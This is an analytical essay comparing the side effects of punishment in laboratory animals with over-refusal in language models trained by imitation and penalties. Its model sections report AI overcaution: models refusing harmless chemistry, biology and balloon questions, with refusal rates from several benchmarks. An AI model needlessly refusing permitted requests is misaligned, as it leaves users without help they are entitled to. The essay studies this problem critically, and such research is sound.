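# Side effects of punishment in animals compared with over-refusal in penalized language models

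## Punishment, training penalties and what is being compared

Punishment often changes more than the behavior it follows. Behavior analysts call these other changes side effects. In a standard laboratory case, a rat that gets a shock for pressing one lever also presses a second lever less, although pressing the second lever has only ever produced food. Something similar seems to happen in language models. Developers train them to refuse requests for help with weapons or dangerous substances, and some of the models then refuse harmless chemistry requests too. In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two chemistry models to refuse procedures involving hazardous molecules. One model refused none of a set of ordinary tasks about safe molecules before the training and 11% to 16% of them afterwards. The other model's refusal rate rose from at most 1% to between 35% and 38%.

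Needless refusal in language models clearly resembles the side effects of punishment in animals, but the resemblance is hard to interpret. The two chemistry models learned to refuse by imitating example answers, with some added training in recognizing hazards, and no one scored or penalized anything they wrote. Whether needless refusal is a side effect of punishment therefore depends on what counts as punishment and where, if anywhere, it occurs in a language model's training.

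### What behavior analysts mean by punishment

Nathan Azrin and William Holz (1966) defined punishment as a consequence of a response that makes that response less frequent. Unlike the everyday word, the technical term does not require suffering or wrongdoing. Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, give the example of a teacher who says "No" after a student answers "four" when asked what one plus one is. The "No" was punishment only if the student gives that answer less often afterwards. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* gives the example of a kiss that acts as a punisher. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, do not count a shock as a punisher if it is so weak that an animal detects it but goes on responding as before.

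B. F. Skinner, the main founder of behavior analysis, defined punishment by procedure instead. In 1953 he held that it is the act of presenting something aversive, or taking away something rewarding, after a response, whether or not responding then falls. On that view punishment is not a separate process, and any drop in responding has another cause, mainly that the animal learns to do other things that keep the shock away. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto (2019), in *B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment*, trace how Skinner started out close to the functional definition in 1935 and was doubting it by 1938. The dispute remains open, though most behavior analysts side with Azrin and Holz. Their functional definition is also more workable for a comparison with language models, because the procedural one requires a list of things the learner finds aversive, and drawing up such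 a list for a model would assume much of what is in dispute.

"Positive" here means that something is added, and "negative" means that something is removed. In positive punishment, the response produces something, such as a shock, a puff of air or a bitter taste. In negative punishment, it takes something away, such as food or money. Negative reinforcement is close to the opposite of punishment, despite its name. A response becomes more frequent because it ends or prevents an unpleasant event, as when a rat learns to press a lever that switches off a shock.

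Extinction also makes a response rarer, but by withdrawing the reward that kept it going. A rat whose presses no longer bring food stops pressing. A rat punished by shock still gets the food, but it also gets the shock. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* treats this as the main difference between the two procedures. Extinction is harder to distinguish from negative punishment. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and his co-authors explain that in negative punishment the reward is withheld only if the animal responds, while in extinction the response doesn't affect whether the reward arrives. These distinctions matter here because a low score for a model's answer could count as either an added penalty or a missing reward.

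Four side effects of punishment recur in the literature. In conditioned fear, the places and signals that accompany the punisher come to provoke defensive reactions such as freezing, and ongoing rewarded behavior drops while the signal is present (conditioned suppression). Generalized suppression is a reduction in behavior that was not punished, such as the rat's pressing of the second lever. Aggression is attacking whatever or whoever is near when the punisher arrives. Avoidance of the punisher means escaping or keeping away from the individual or setting that delivers the punishment. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* cites recent research suggesting that these side effects may be less widespread than the field long believed.

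### How developers train a language model

A language model uses a set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next word fragment. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that came next. The pretrained model continues text fluently but has no consistent tendency to answer questions or refuse them.

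Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. People or other models write example answers to example prompts, and the same kind of adjustment makes those answers more probable. A developer who wants refusals includes them among the examples, and no answer is scored. This is not punishment under the functional definition. Making a refusal more likely does make a helpful answer to the same prompt less likely, since probabilities sum to one, but the model never produced the helpful answer and no consequence followed from it.

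In preference training, raters see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Human ratings are expensive, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices as a numerical score. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

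In reinforcement learning the language model writes its own answers, a reward model or some other grader scores them, and the weights shift toward answers that score well. The basic rule is the policy gradient, which moves the weights along the average of

R × ∂ log π / ∂θ

Here π is the probability the model assigned to its answer, θ stands for the weights and R is the score. The derivative gives the direction of change in the weights that would make that answer more probable. The update moves the weights in that direction if R is positive and in the opposite direction if R is negative, in proportion to the size of R.

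A training penalty is a low or negative score for an output, which changes the weights. How low a score must be to work as a penalty depends on the baseline that developers subtract from it. Penalties can be quite specific. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists one for counseling replies that spend three or more sentences restating a person's words before asking a question. If such replies then become rarer, the penalty fully meets Azrin and Holz's definition. It involves no pain, but the definition doesn't require any. Like the ineffective "No", a penalty that leaves the model's outputs unchanged is not punishment.

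### What counts as too much caution

Over-refusal means declining a request that is harmless and allowed. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) show a small model that refuses to explain how to blow up a house, as intended, but also refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. Hedging is a milder problem in which the model answers but adds unnecessary warnings, qualifications or vagueness, such as a paragraph on burns in a recipe for boiled eggs. Topic avoidance means refusing or deflecting requests across a whole subject because some of them are harmful. Biology is the usual example. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle dangerous biology, many existing safety measures refuse broad categories of biological content as a precaution.

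Many companies run a filter, a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them, so some refusals that users see don't come from the model. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) attributes the high refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus on biology questions to such filters. A filter can be overcautious too, but its mistakes aren't evidence of how penalties changed the model's weights.

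Published refusal rates often combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the provider's filter. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked commercial models how to synthesize 50 harmless molecules. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused 92% to 96% of the time, depending on how much reasoning the setting allowed, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 26% to 39% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused none. Fable 5 also refused between 38 and 75 of 800 simple questions about molecules, comparable to counting the rings in one. These results show that over-refusal was still a problem in some leading models in mid-2026 and negligible in others, but not what caused it, because they do not separate the model's refusals from the filter's blocks.

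### Penalties, criticism and shocks

To penalize a model in training, a grader scores an answer the model has written, and software uses the score to alter the model's weights. The score does not have to appear in the text the model reads. The result is a slightly different model with no record of the event.

Unlike a training penalty, criticism in a conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts feedback by when it takes effect. When a user points out an error in step 3 of a calculation, the model reads the remark and redirects its current answer, but the next conversation starts from the same place. A rater's judgment that one answer is better than another because it covers an unusual case can become training data, and then it affects every later conversation. The reason is often lost by then, because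 preference training can reduce a verbal judgment to a single number.

The distinction between criticism in a conversation and a training penalty is not always sharp. Some systems store criticism in a memory that the model rereads later. Developers can collect old conversations and train on them. In one family of methods, the model reads a written critique during training and its weights change as well. Ordinarily, though, a user's criticism does not change the model's weights, so an apologetic or flustered reply to an angry user is no evidence about the effects of training penalties.

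A shock that changes an animal's future behavior is also an event the animal perceives, so the animal can learn other things from it. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe several ways this happens. If a shock regularly comes just before food, it becomes less aversive. If shocks occur in periods when pressing a lever produces no food, the shock becomes a signal that pressing is useless, and the rat may stop for that reason and not because the shock hurts. If shocks occur in periods when pressing does produce food, the rat may press more. The chamber and the lever also become signals for the shock, which is how the rat comes to fear them.

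Punishment can work without pain. In the computer game used in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, one of two responses sometimes brought up a spaceship whose attack took a fifth of the players' points, and players came to prefer the other response. The players saw themselves lose points, but a model in training has no counterpart to seeing a penalty. A training penalty therefore has no obvious way to produce side effects that depend on perceiving the punishing event, as fear of a place or an attack on a neighbor presumably does. It might still produce generalized suppression, if a reduction in one behavior can spread to others without the learner registering what caused it.

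### Three possible answers

Punishment in animals and penalties in language models may share only a name. People call low scores "punishment", know that punishment makes animals timid, and so assume that it makes models timid too. If that is the only link, over-refusal should appear just as readily without penalties, and there is some evidence that it does. Kim and Kim fine-tuned a base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, without using scores. The model then answered only 39% of a set of harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. When they cut the stock refusal sentence from the safety examples but kept the explanation of the danger, the figure rose to 71%, while the model still complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests. The wording of the examples therefore changed the rate of over-refusal in a model that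 had never been penalized. For models trained by imitation alone, this nearly settles whether over-refusal requires penalties. Many chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, where penalties may add to the over-refusal learned by imitation. Testing this would require training copies of a model on the same prompts with and without penalties, bringing them to the same rate of harmful answers, and counting the needless refusals.

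If the penalties do add to over-refusal, then over-refusal is at least partly a side effect of punishment in the functional sense, but its cause could still be unrelated to what happens in the rat. A grader that penalizes harmful answers heavily and needless refusals little or not at all would make refusing the higher-scoring choice whenever a request is ambiguous, without any role for fear. Good evidence for a difference in cause would be that a model's over-refusal disappears when developers start penalizing needless refusals and leave the penalty for harmful answers unchanged, while suppression in animals comes and goes with their fear.

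The strongest claim is that generalized suppression in animals and over-refusal in models share a mechanism that doesn't require emotion. Learners carry what they learn in one situation over to others they treat as similar, and a learned reduction in behavior could carry over in the same way as a learned increase. Over-refusal would then be a functional analogue of generalized suppression, meaning that the two have corresponding causes and effects, whatever inner states accompany them. For this to hold in models, penalties would have to spread refusal to similar requests even when the scoring also penalizes needless refusals fairly. In animals, some suppression of unpunished behavior would have to remain when fear is absent. That may be the harder condition to meet, because in the experiments that Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues review, the rats that press less on the unpunished lever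 are also the rats that freeze.

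## Fear and the spread of suppression in punished animals

A rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever can learn that pressing brings the shock, which psychologists call response-outcome learning. It can also learn that something in its surroundings predicts the shock, such as the chamber, the lever's position or the sound of the lever sliding into place. This is stimulus-outcome learning, often called Pavlovian, and it doesn't depend on what the animal does. Either kind of learning will make the rat press less, so Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues warn in their 2018 review that the cause of a drop in pressing is always ambiguous at first.

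On the standard account, fear and the suppression of unpunished behavior both come from stimulus-outcome learning, not response-outcome learning. A rat that expects shock in the chamber is afraid there and works less for food in general. If it has learned only that pressing a particular lever brings shock, it has no reason to change anything else it does.

Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, describes a 1955 experiment in which Hunt and Brady compared punishment with shocks that didn't depend on behavior. Rats pressed a lever for food, and from time to time a three-minute signal came on. In one group, every press during the signal brought a shock. In the other, two shocks came at the end of the signal whatever the rats did. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal, but the rats whose shocks didn't depend on pressing crouched, froze and defecated,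 while the punished rats kept starting to press and breaking off. The frightened rats also pressed less on days without the signal, and their suppression lasted longer once the shocks had ended.

Church adds that neither this experiment nor a similar one with pigeons gave the two groups the same number of shocks. Giving each control rat the same shocks that a partner receives for pressing would match the numbers but bias the comparison. If the partner is more sensitive to shock, it soon stops pressing, the shocks stop for both, and the control rat carries on pressing. If the control rat is more sensitive, it stops early, but its partner keeps producing shocks for both until it stops too. The control rats would therefore press more on average even if the link between pressing and shock made no difference.

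Lichtenstein's experiment with dogs (1950), which Church also reports, separates fear from punishment in another way. Ten dogs got a shock to the foreleg as they began to eat. They refused food after 1.7 shocks on average and did not eat again in the apparatus on three later days of testing. Three other dogs got the shock when the food appeared, before they began to eat, and did not come to refuse food. Church suggests that a dog shocked at that point may fear the food without being afraid to eat it. This second group was small, but its result fits Hunt and Brady's.

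### Conditioned suppression

In 1941, William Estes and B. F. Skinner published the classic demonstration that fear suppresses rewarded behavior. Blackman describes their procedure in *Conditioned Suppression and the Effects of Classical Conditioning on Operant Behavior*. Rats pressed a lever for food that became available every four minutes. Once their pressing was steady, a tone came on for three minutes and ended with a shock they could not avoid or escape. The shock was apparently mild, since it did not disturb their pressing when first delivered. After repeated pairings of tone and shock, the rats pressed at about a third of their normal rate during the tone, even though pressing had no effect on the shock and still produced food.

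Researchers usually measure conditioned suppression with the suppression ratio,

B / (A + B)

where B is responding during the signal and A is responding in an equal period just before it. Suppose a rat presses 40 times in the minute before a tone and 10 times during a one-minute tone. Its ratio is 10 / (40 + 10), or 0.2. A rat that stops completely scores 0, and a rat that the tone doesn't affect scores 0.5. Estes and Skinner's drop to a third corresponds to 0.25. Some researchers divide B by A instead, and in their papers 0.5 means that responding has halved.

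The ratio can miss fear of the whole chamber. A rat that pressed 40 times a minute before its first shock might now press four times in the minute before the tone and four times during it. Its ratio is 0.5, the score for no suppression, although its pressing has fallen by 90%. To detect this fear, an experimenter has to compare the rat's current pressing rate with its rate before the shocks began.

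The ratio also reflects more than fear. Blackman describes an experiment by Stein, Sidman and Brady (1958) in which the warning signal lasted anywhere from 30 seconds to 50 minutes. The rats stopped pressing only as much as they could without losing more than about a tenth of the available food. They stopped completely for short, rare signals and only partly for signals that filled much of the session. Lyon (1964) found more suppression in pigeons where food was scarce than where it was plentiful. A weak effect on pressing can therefore mean either that the animal isn't very afraid or that it would lose a lot of food by stopping.

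How much fear a signal causes depends on how well it predicts shock, not just on whether the two occur together. Rescorla (1968) showed this in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, using 80 rats in ten groups. The CS, or conditioned stimulus, was a two-minute tone. He varied the probability of a shock during the tone and, separately, during two minutes without it. When shocks came only during the tone, at probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the suppression ratios were about 0.2, 0.1 and 0. When shocks were just as likely without the tone, the ratio stayed near 0.5. The tone hardly affected pressing in rats with a shock probability of 0.4 throughout, even though they got far more shocks during the tone than rats with a probability of 0.1 during the tone and none outside it.

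Rescorla gave the shocks in different chambers from the ones where the rats pressed for food, so his experiment can't show whether the rats that got unpredictable shocks feared the shock chamber instead of the tone.

### Two levers, one of them punished

To separate response-outcome from stimulus-outcome learning, experimenters train a rat to press two levers for food and then punish presses on only one. A rat that has learned that pressing this lever causes punishment should avoid it and keep pressing the other, while a rat that has learned to fear the chamber should press both less. A rat might also fear the punished lever's location, so some experimenters use a single lever and punish, for example, lifting it but not pressing it.

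If researchers treat any drop in pressing on the unpunished lever as fear, the claim that only fear suppresses unpunished behavior risks being circular. The defense is that the rats showing such a drop also freeze, which is a separate sign of fear.

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, ran the two-lever test on 48 rats, 18 of them female. Each lever produced food about every 30 seconds if the rat kept pressing. Over six daily one-hour sessions, pressing one lever also turned on a ten-second signal that ended in a half-second shock, at most about once a minute. Pressing the other lever turned on a different signal and never produced a shock. In each rat, the experimenters measured punishment learning by how much it avoided the punished lever between signals, and fear by how much it slowed its pressing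 on both levers during the shock signal.

As a group, the rats avoided the punished lever from the first session. Their preference for the safe lever grew over the six sessions because pressing on it recovered, while pressing on the punished lever stayed about equally low.

When the experimenters used a statistical method to sort the rats by similarity of behavior, they found a sharp split that the group average had obscured: 15 rats strongly avoided the punished lever, and 33 avoided it only weakly. The two groups had pressed equally for food before any shocks, and the shock signal suppressed their pressing to a similar degree. Across all 48 rats, the only significant correlation between fear and punishment learning was negative and appeared on the first day. So the 33 rats that avoided the lever only weakly were still afraid of the shock. They had probably not learned that their own pressing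 produced it, although the experimenters could not rule out that they had learned this and failed to act on it.

These 33 rats pressed both levers somewhat less than before punishment, while the 15 sensitive rats significantly cut back only on the punished lever. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues interpret the drop on both levers as weak, general fear in rats that behaved as though they were not causing the shocks. Rats behave similarly when shocks arrive regardless of what they do. If this interpretation is right, suppression spreads more in animals that have learned less about what is being punished.

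The evidence for the spread of suppression is weaker than the evidence that fear and punishment learning are independent. Pressing on the safe lever fell significantly in the insensitive group and not in the sensitive group, but the difference between the groups was not significant. It became significant only when the experimenters sorted the rats into three groups instead of two. They also measured only lever pressing, so they inferred general fear from the drop in pressing and then used that fear to explain the same drop.

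The three-way sorting also identified four "hyper-sensitive" rats, all female. These rats pressed the safe lever far less than before for four sessions, but returned to their old rate by the fifth. In the later sessions, they avoided the punished lever more than any other group. In the early sessions, however, they pressed more during the shock signal than outside it. They may have feared the whole chamber so much that they pressed too little between signals for the ratio of the two rates to be useful.

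Brain damage can impair punishment learning without removing fear. Ma, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues (2020), in *Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Regulates Instrumental Conditioned Punishment, but not Pavlovian Conditioned Fear*, used the same two-lever procedure after destroying a small region at the front of the brain in some of their rats. These rats did not learn to avoid the punished lever, but the shock signal still suppressed their pressing. Rats that had learned to avoid the lever before the damage could relearn this afterwards. The experiment did not show punishment learning without fear, and it leaves open whether suppression can spread without fear.

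People split in much the same way as rats. In the points game used in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, 92 of 135 players never learned to avoid the punished response, about the same share as among the rats. These players disliked losing points as much as the other 43 did and knew which spaceship signaled an attack, but they had not worked out which of their own clicks caused it.

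In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the game to 267 people in 24 countries. After three rounds with losses, they told the players which clicks were attracting the pirates. Some players had already been avoiding those clicks. Others began avoiding them once they were told, so their difficulty had been identifying the cause. A third group kept making those clicks even after being told.

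### Why fear usually fades

Fear tends to be strongest early in punishment training. The first shocks follow a lever press, but they also follow the sight of the lever, the sound of it sliding in, and the other features of the chamber. The animal has had little chance to learn which of these predicts shock. Once it learns to make the punished response less often, it spends long stretches in the chamber without a shock, so the chamber stops predicting shock and no longer sustains the fear.

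The 2019 experiment shows this in the 17 rats that learned well, classed as sensitive in the three-way sorting. They pressed the safe lever less than before punishment in the first two sessions, and more than before from the third session on. If the experiment had ended after two days, it would have found generalized suppression and missed the later increase. It doesn't establish how often such side effects appear in practice, where people rarely have this much control over the punishment.

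Anything that obscures the link between response and punisher should slow this process. In the 2019 experiment, most presses on the punished lever went unpunished, which the experimenters suspect is one reason so many rats never learned to avoid it. The ten-second signal probably also made learning harder. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues explain in their review that when a signal between the response and the shock predicts the shock better than the response does, the animal learns about the signal and learns less about the response. Punishing every press, or every fifth or tenth, links the shock more closely to pressing. Rats punished this way still show fear at first, but it fades as their avoidance of the punished response grows.

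Delay also weakens the link between a response and its punishment. In an experiment by Kamin (1959), rats that had learned to run to the other side of a box to avoid a shock then received shocks for running. Some got the shock at once and others up to 40 seconds later. The longer the delay, the more slowly they gave up running. Even with a 40-second delay, though, rats gave up sooner than those that got no shocks. Kamin attributed the difference to a general emotional effect of shock that does not require a close connection with the response.

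The strength of a punisher affects both how much a response falls and how selective the fall is. Stronger punishment does not necessarily make it clearer to the animal what it is being punished for. Church cites a finding by Annau and Kamin (1961) that a shock of 0.28 milliamperes was too weak to make rats slow down during a warning signal but strong enough to suppress a response that produced the shock. Weak shocks can therefore punish without causing measurable fear. Conditioned suppression grows as the shock gets stronger, and Church expected that with very strong shocks animals would hardly respond at all, whether or not the shocks depended on what they did. The experimenter could then no longer tell the effects of punishment from those of fear.

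### Spread to similar situations

Suppression of a single response can also spread from one situation to another. In *Stimulus Generalization of the Effects of Punishment*, Honig and Slivka (1964) trained three pigeons to peck a key for food. The key lit up in seven colors in random order, from blue-green (490 nanometers, or nm) to orange (610 nm). Once the birds pecked equally at all seven, pecks at the middle color, green (550 nm), began to bring a brief shock, though food remained available at every color.

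At first the birds pecked less across a broad range of colors, including colors that had never come with a shock. As testing went on, the drop became more concentrated around the punished color. The pecking rates plotted against wavelength form a generalization gradient, lowest at the punished color and higher further from it. Honig and Slivka think two processes shaped this gradient, with the effect of punishment spreading to similar colors while the birds gradually learned to tell the punished color from the safe ones. That learning would have been much harder if the birds had stopped pecking at the safe colors altogether, because a bird has to peck to find out that a peck brings food and no shock.

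Fear in people follows similar gradients. In *Pre-Learning Stress That Is Temporally Removed from Acquisition Impairs Fear Learning*, people startled most at the stimulus they had learned to fear, and less as stimuli became more like the safe one. *Generalization Gradients in Cued and Contextual Pain-Related Fear* compared predictable and unpredictable pain. In people who had learned that a signal predicted pain, startle responses fell steadily as new stimuli became less like that signal, but there was no such gradient in people whose pain had been unpredictable. Even with predictable pain, the gradient had disappeared by the second block of tests.

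The pigeon experiment cannot show whether fear produced the gradient, because the birds had only one response to make. A pigeon that slows down at 530 nanometers may fear a color that resembles the dangerous one. It may instead have learned that pecking at green brings shock and be treating 530 nanometers as green. In that case, response-outcome learning has spread, and fear is not needed to explain the slowing.

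Blocking experiments give some support to the explanation without fear. In blocking, an animal that already expects a shock after one signal learns little about a second signal added to it. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report that two signals for shock block each other, as do two signals that a response is currently being punished. But a signal for shock doesn't block a signal for punishment, or vice versa. Animals evidently learn something different about a punishment signal than about a fear signal. A color that signals when pecking is punished could be a punishment signal of this kind, and what the bird has learned about it could spread to similar colors.

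The standard account therefore needs a qualification. Two-lever experiments show that response-outcome learning is specific to the response, but they cannot show that it is also specific to the situation, because they keep the situation constant. Suppression that spreads from one lever to another probably requires fear, but suppression that spreads from pecking at one color to pecking at a similar one may not.

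### Recovery when punishment stops

Punished behavior often recovers once the punishment stops. When Honig and Slivka stopped the shocks, their pigeons pecked more at all seven colors, and two of the three birds returned to pecking them equally. Punished responses generally recover faster than fear fades.

The stronger the punisher, the less completely a response recovers. Church distinguishes shocks that suppress a response temporarily, those that allow only partial recovery, and those that allow none. An animal that stops responding completely gets no evidence that the danger has passed. Church mentions hungry cats that had received a shock or a blast of air while eating. Most of them refused to eat in the apparatus for months, even though they weren't punished again.

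Estes argued in 1944 that punishment has only an indirect and temporary effect. He had found that when pressing a lever no longer produced food, rats stopped pressing sooner if they were also shocked, but pressed more again once the shocks ended. Azrin and Holz later proposed another explanation. The shocks had come only while there was no food, so the rats might have taken them as a sign that pressing was useless and pressed more again when that sign was gone.

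Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, tested for the effect that Azrin and Holz proposed by giving some rats shocks while food was still available, so that shock would not signal an absence of food. They found some sign of the effect in the rats that had first worked for food without shocks. All the other changes in pressing seemed to come from the unpleasantness of the shocks arriving or ending. They accept that punishment often has temporary effects, but deny that this makes it a different kind of process from reward.

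Suppression can also disappear when the animal moves somewhere else, an effect called renewal. A rat learns to press a lever for food in one chamber, then gets shocks for pressing in a second chamber and stops. It presses again when it returns to the first chamber, or when it enters a third where it has been neither trained nor punished. Experimenters have found renewal in rats working for food and in rats working for alcohol.

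The result in the third chamber is more surprising, because the rat carries over what it learned about food but much less of what it learned about shock. If suppression simply spread by similarity, it should carry over to a new chamber about as readily as pressing does. Extinction shows the same pattern, so some researchers suggest that animals learn about context similarly in both cases, although the brain mechanisms only partly overlap. Suppression in rats can therefore spread too widely within the place where punishment happened and too little outside it.

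### What to expect from other learners

Some of these results lead to predictions for any learner that stops making responses because of their consequences. Penalizing a response in one situation should also reduce it in similar situations, especially the most similar ones. This spread of suppression should narrow as the learner keeps responding in the similar situations and still gets rewarded. If it stops responding in them, or responds without reward, the spread should last.

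Rats suppress unrelated behavior mainly when they are afraid, which is usually early in training or when they have not learned what brings the shock. A learner that cannot feel fear would not suppress behavior for this reason, but it could still give up harmless behavior if it could not tell what it had done to cause the penalties. Clearer penalties should then restore the harmless behavior, even if they are just as large and frequent.

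## Aggression, avoidance of the punisher and how common the side effects are

A rat alone in a chamber with a lever can show fear and general suppression. Experimenters had to provide something to attack when they tested for aggression, and somewhere to go when they tested for avoidance of the punisher.

### Fighting between shocked rats

The classic evidence on aggression comes from a 1962 study in which Roger Ulrich and Nathan Azrin gave pairs of untrained rats brief shocks through the floor of a small chamber. Almost immediately after a shock, the rats reared up facing each other and struck out with their forepaws. Ulrich and Azrin called this reflexive fighting because it was quick and seemed unlearned.

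The rats fought after about 90% of the shocks when they had a quarter of a square foot of floor, but after only about 2% when they had four square feet. A heated floor also set off fighting, but a cold floor and loud noise did not. Guinea pigs did not fight when shocked.

Ulrich and Azrin shocked the rats regardless of what they were doing, so the shocks did not punish any response. The experiment therefore shows that pain makes rats fight at close quarters, although behavior analysts have often cited it as evidence that punishment causes aggression. A painful punisher presumably also makes rats fight, since a shock hurts just as much when a lever press causes it. But a punished animal, unlike these rats, can avoid further shocks by no longer making the response, and once it has learned this, little remains to provoke it.

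Whether an animal can escape seems to make a large difference to how much it attacks. In the experiments reported in *Attack, Avoidance, and Escape Reactions to Aversive Shock* (1967), animals stopped attacking once they could escape the shock. Attacking slowed their escape only at first, when they were too busy attacking to learn how to get away. When biting prevented the shock, they were unusually quick to learn to bite. Rats that have been through a series of inescapable shocks also fight much less when shocked again later.

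Punishment can also reduce aggression. In a 1969 experiment by Baenninger and Grossman, pairs of rats fought when their tails were pinched, and shocking their paws for fighting suppressed it, according to the abstract reproduced on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behavior analysts. The site also describes an experiment in which the same shock both started and suppressed fighting. A first shock started a fight, and a second then came on and lasted until the rats stopped. Fighting nearly disappeared when the experimenters used the second shock and returned when they left it out. Because the rats could end the second shock by separating, the procedure mixed punishment of fighting with negative reinforcement of stopping. Still, whether shock increased or reduced fighting depended on how it was related to the rats' behavior.

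Animals can also become aggressive when nothing painful happens. In 1966 Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake let pigeons earn food and then stopped the food. The pigeons attacked a restrained pigeon that was within reach. Stopping the reward in this way is called extinction, and therapists often recommend it as a gentler alternative to punishment. Azrin (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that the aggression depended on how many food rewards had come before, whether the bird was hungry, its social history and how much work the food had required.

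### Escape from punishment

In *Motivational Aspects of Escape from Punishment* (Azrin, Hake and colleagues, 1965), pigeons pecked a key for food, and pecking also brought shocks. By pecking another key, a bird could change the signal lights and start a period in which it could peck for food without being shocked. As the shocks got stronger, the birds made fewer punished pecks and more escape pecks. They escaped even when this reduced the amount of food they got, and even when each escape took many pecks.

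The birds also escaped from shocks so weak that they barely reduced pecking for food when no escape was available. An experimenter who recorded only the punished pecks would have concluded that these shocks hardly mattered. Mild punishment can therefore have a much larger effect on behavior when there is an unpunished alternative.

Animals also escape from situations that involve no punishment. Azrin reported in 1961 that pigeons earning food through long runs of pecking sometimes pecked a second key that paused the food schedule for a while. They were not being shocked, and the pause only took away their chance to earn food. They spent more time in these pauses when each portion of food required more pecks.

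Avoidance of a person requires that the person first become aversive through association with the punisher. Hake and Azrin found in 1965 that a signal paired with shock could itself punish pecking in pigeons. A teacher or parent who often punishes could become aversive in the same way, but most teachers and parents also provide food, help and company, which the signal did not. The experiment makes avoidance of such people plausible but does not show how often it happens.

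Skinner used the term countercontrol for behavior that resists or discourages someone else's attempts at control. He described an active form, such as hitting back, and a passive form, such as ignoring the instruction. Either can make control unrewarding or unpleasant for the person attempting it. Authors have applied the idea to families, wars and resistance to public-health rules, but have seldom tested it in experiments. When a language model refuses a request during training, the refusal does not discourage the grader and often earns a high score, so it differs from passive countercontrol even though it may look similar.

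### Sidman's case against coercion

The best-known argument that such effects make punishment self-defeating is in *Coercion and Its Fallout* (1989), by Murray Sidman, a behavior analyst who had spent much of his career studying avoidance in the laboratory. *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion* (Sidman, 1993) gives a short version. Sidman argues against coercion in general, by which he means punishment, the threat of it, and negative reinforcement, in which people act as others want in order to escape or avoid something unpleasant.

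Sidman accepts that punishment stops behavior, but he argues that it does nothing else useful. A young offender sent to reform school stops robbing banks while he is there, but he learns no other way to get what he needs and goes back to robbing banks on release. The effect of punishment is temporary unless the punishment is extremely strong, and strong punishment causes other problems. Children punished for not learning come to dislike learning, their teachers and the school building. Workers who are told "produce or else" are quicker to leave their jobs. People also come to fear and avoid those who punish them ("Anyone who uses shock becomes a shock"), and if they cannot get away, they eventually retaliate.

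He also applies the argument to the person who punishes. If a shock stops a client's dangerous behavior even briefly, that success reinforces the therapist's use of shock. After that, not even the therapist can tell whether a new client gets shocks because nothing else works or because shocks have worked before.

One of Sidman's examples involves avoidance that doesn't obviously depend on hatred of the punisher. Under the Code of Hammurabi, a physician could lose his hands if his operation killed a high-ranking patient or destroyed the patient's eye. Sidman supposes that the rule made physicians more careful, but also that many very ill patients went untreated because no physician would take the risk. If he is right, physicians avoided a whole class of patients because some of them would do badly. This is closer to over-refusal in language models than anything in the experiments on fighting,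 though it is only a conjecture about ancient medicine.

Sidman accepts that therapists may have to use punishment to stop someone from injuring themselves immediately. He also accepts in principle that they may use it when every positive method has failed, but he doubts that this condition is often met, and offers to suggest an untried method to anyone who says they have tried everything. He rejects turning emergency measures into a general principle of treatment.

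He says at the start that this shorter version does not go through the experiments. He relies on everyday examples, and defends extrapolating from the laboratory by arguing that keeping quiet about what is known would be more dangerous than going too far. His examples are often believable, but they have no comparison groups. For example, low pay may explain why unhappy workplaces have both more threats and more resignations.

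### The reappraisal by Fontes and Shahan

In *Punishment and its putative fallout* (2021), Fontes and Shahan review the evidence for five of Sidman's concerns: that suppression is temporary, that things associated with punishment become punishers, that punishment increases escape and avoidance, that it causes aggression, and that it leads to countercontrol. They consider all five reasonable, but find little support for the view that these problems are necessarily ubiquitous, long-lasting or specific to punishment.

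Temporary suppression is well documented. Honig and Slivka's pigeons, for instance, pecked more at every color once the shocks stopped. But rewarded behavior also fades when the rewards stop, so impermanence is not unique to punishment. Very strong shocks can also stop a response permanently.

The evidence that conditioned punishers work is sound, but it doesn't establish how long their effects last. A signal paired with shock can suppress the responses that produce the signal, and conditioned fear is among the most reliable findings in psychology. But fear of the chamber usually fades as an animal learns which response brings the shock, and the same may well be true of fear of the people and places Sidman had in mind.

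There is good evidence that punishment leads to escape, because Azrin and colleagues made the shocks depend on pecking. Escape is not specific to punishment, since pigeons also took breaks from earning food. The evidence that punishment leads to aggression is weaker, because the classic experiments used shocks that did not depend on what the animals did. Aggression also occurs in extinction, and punishment can suppress it. Countercontrol has the least experimental support of the five side effects.

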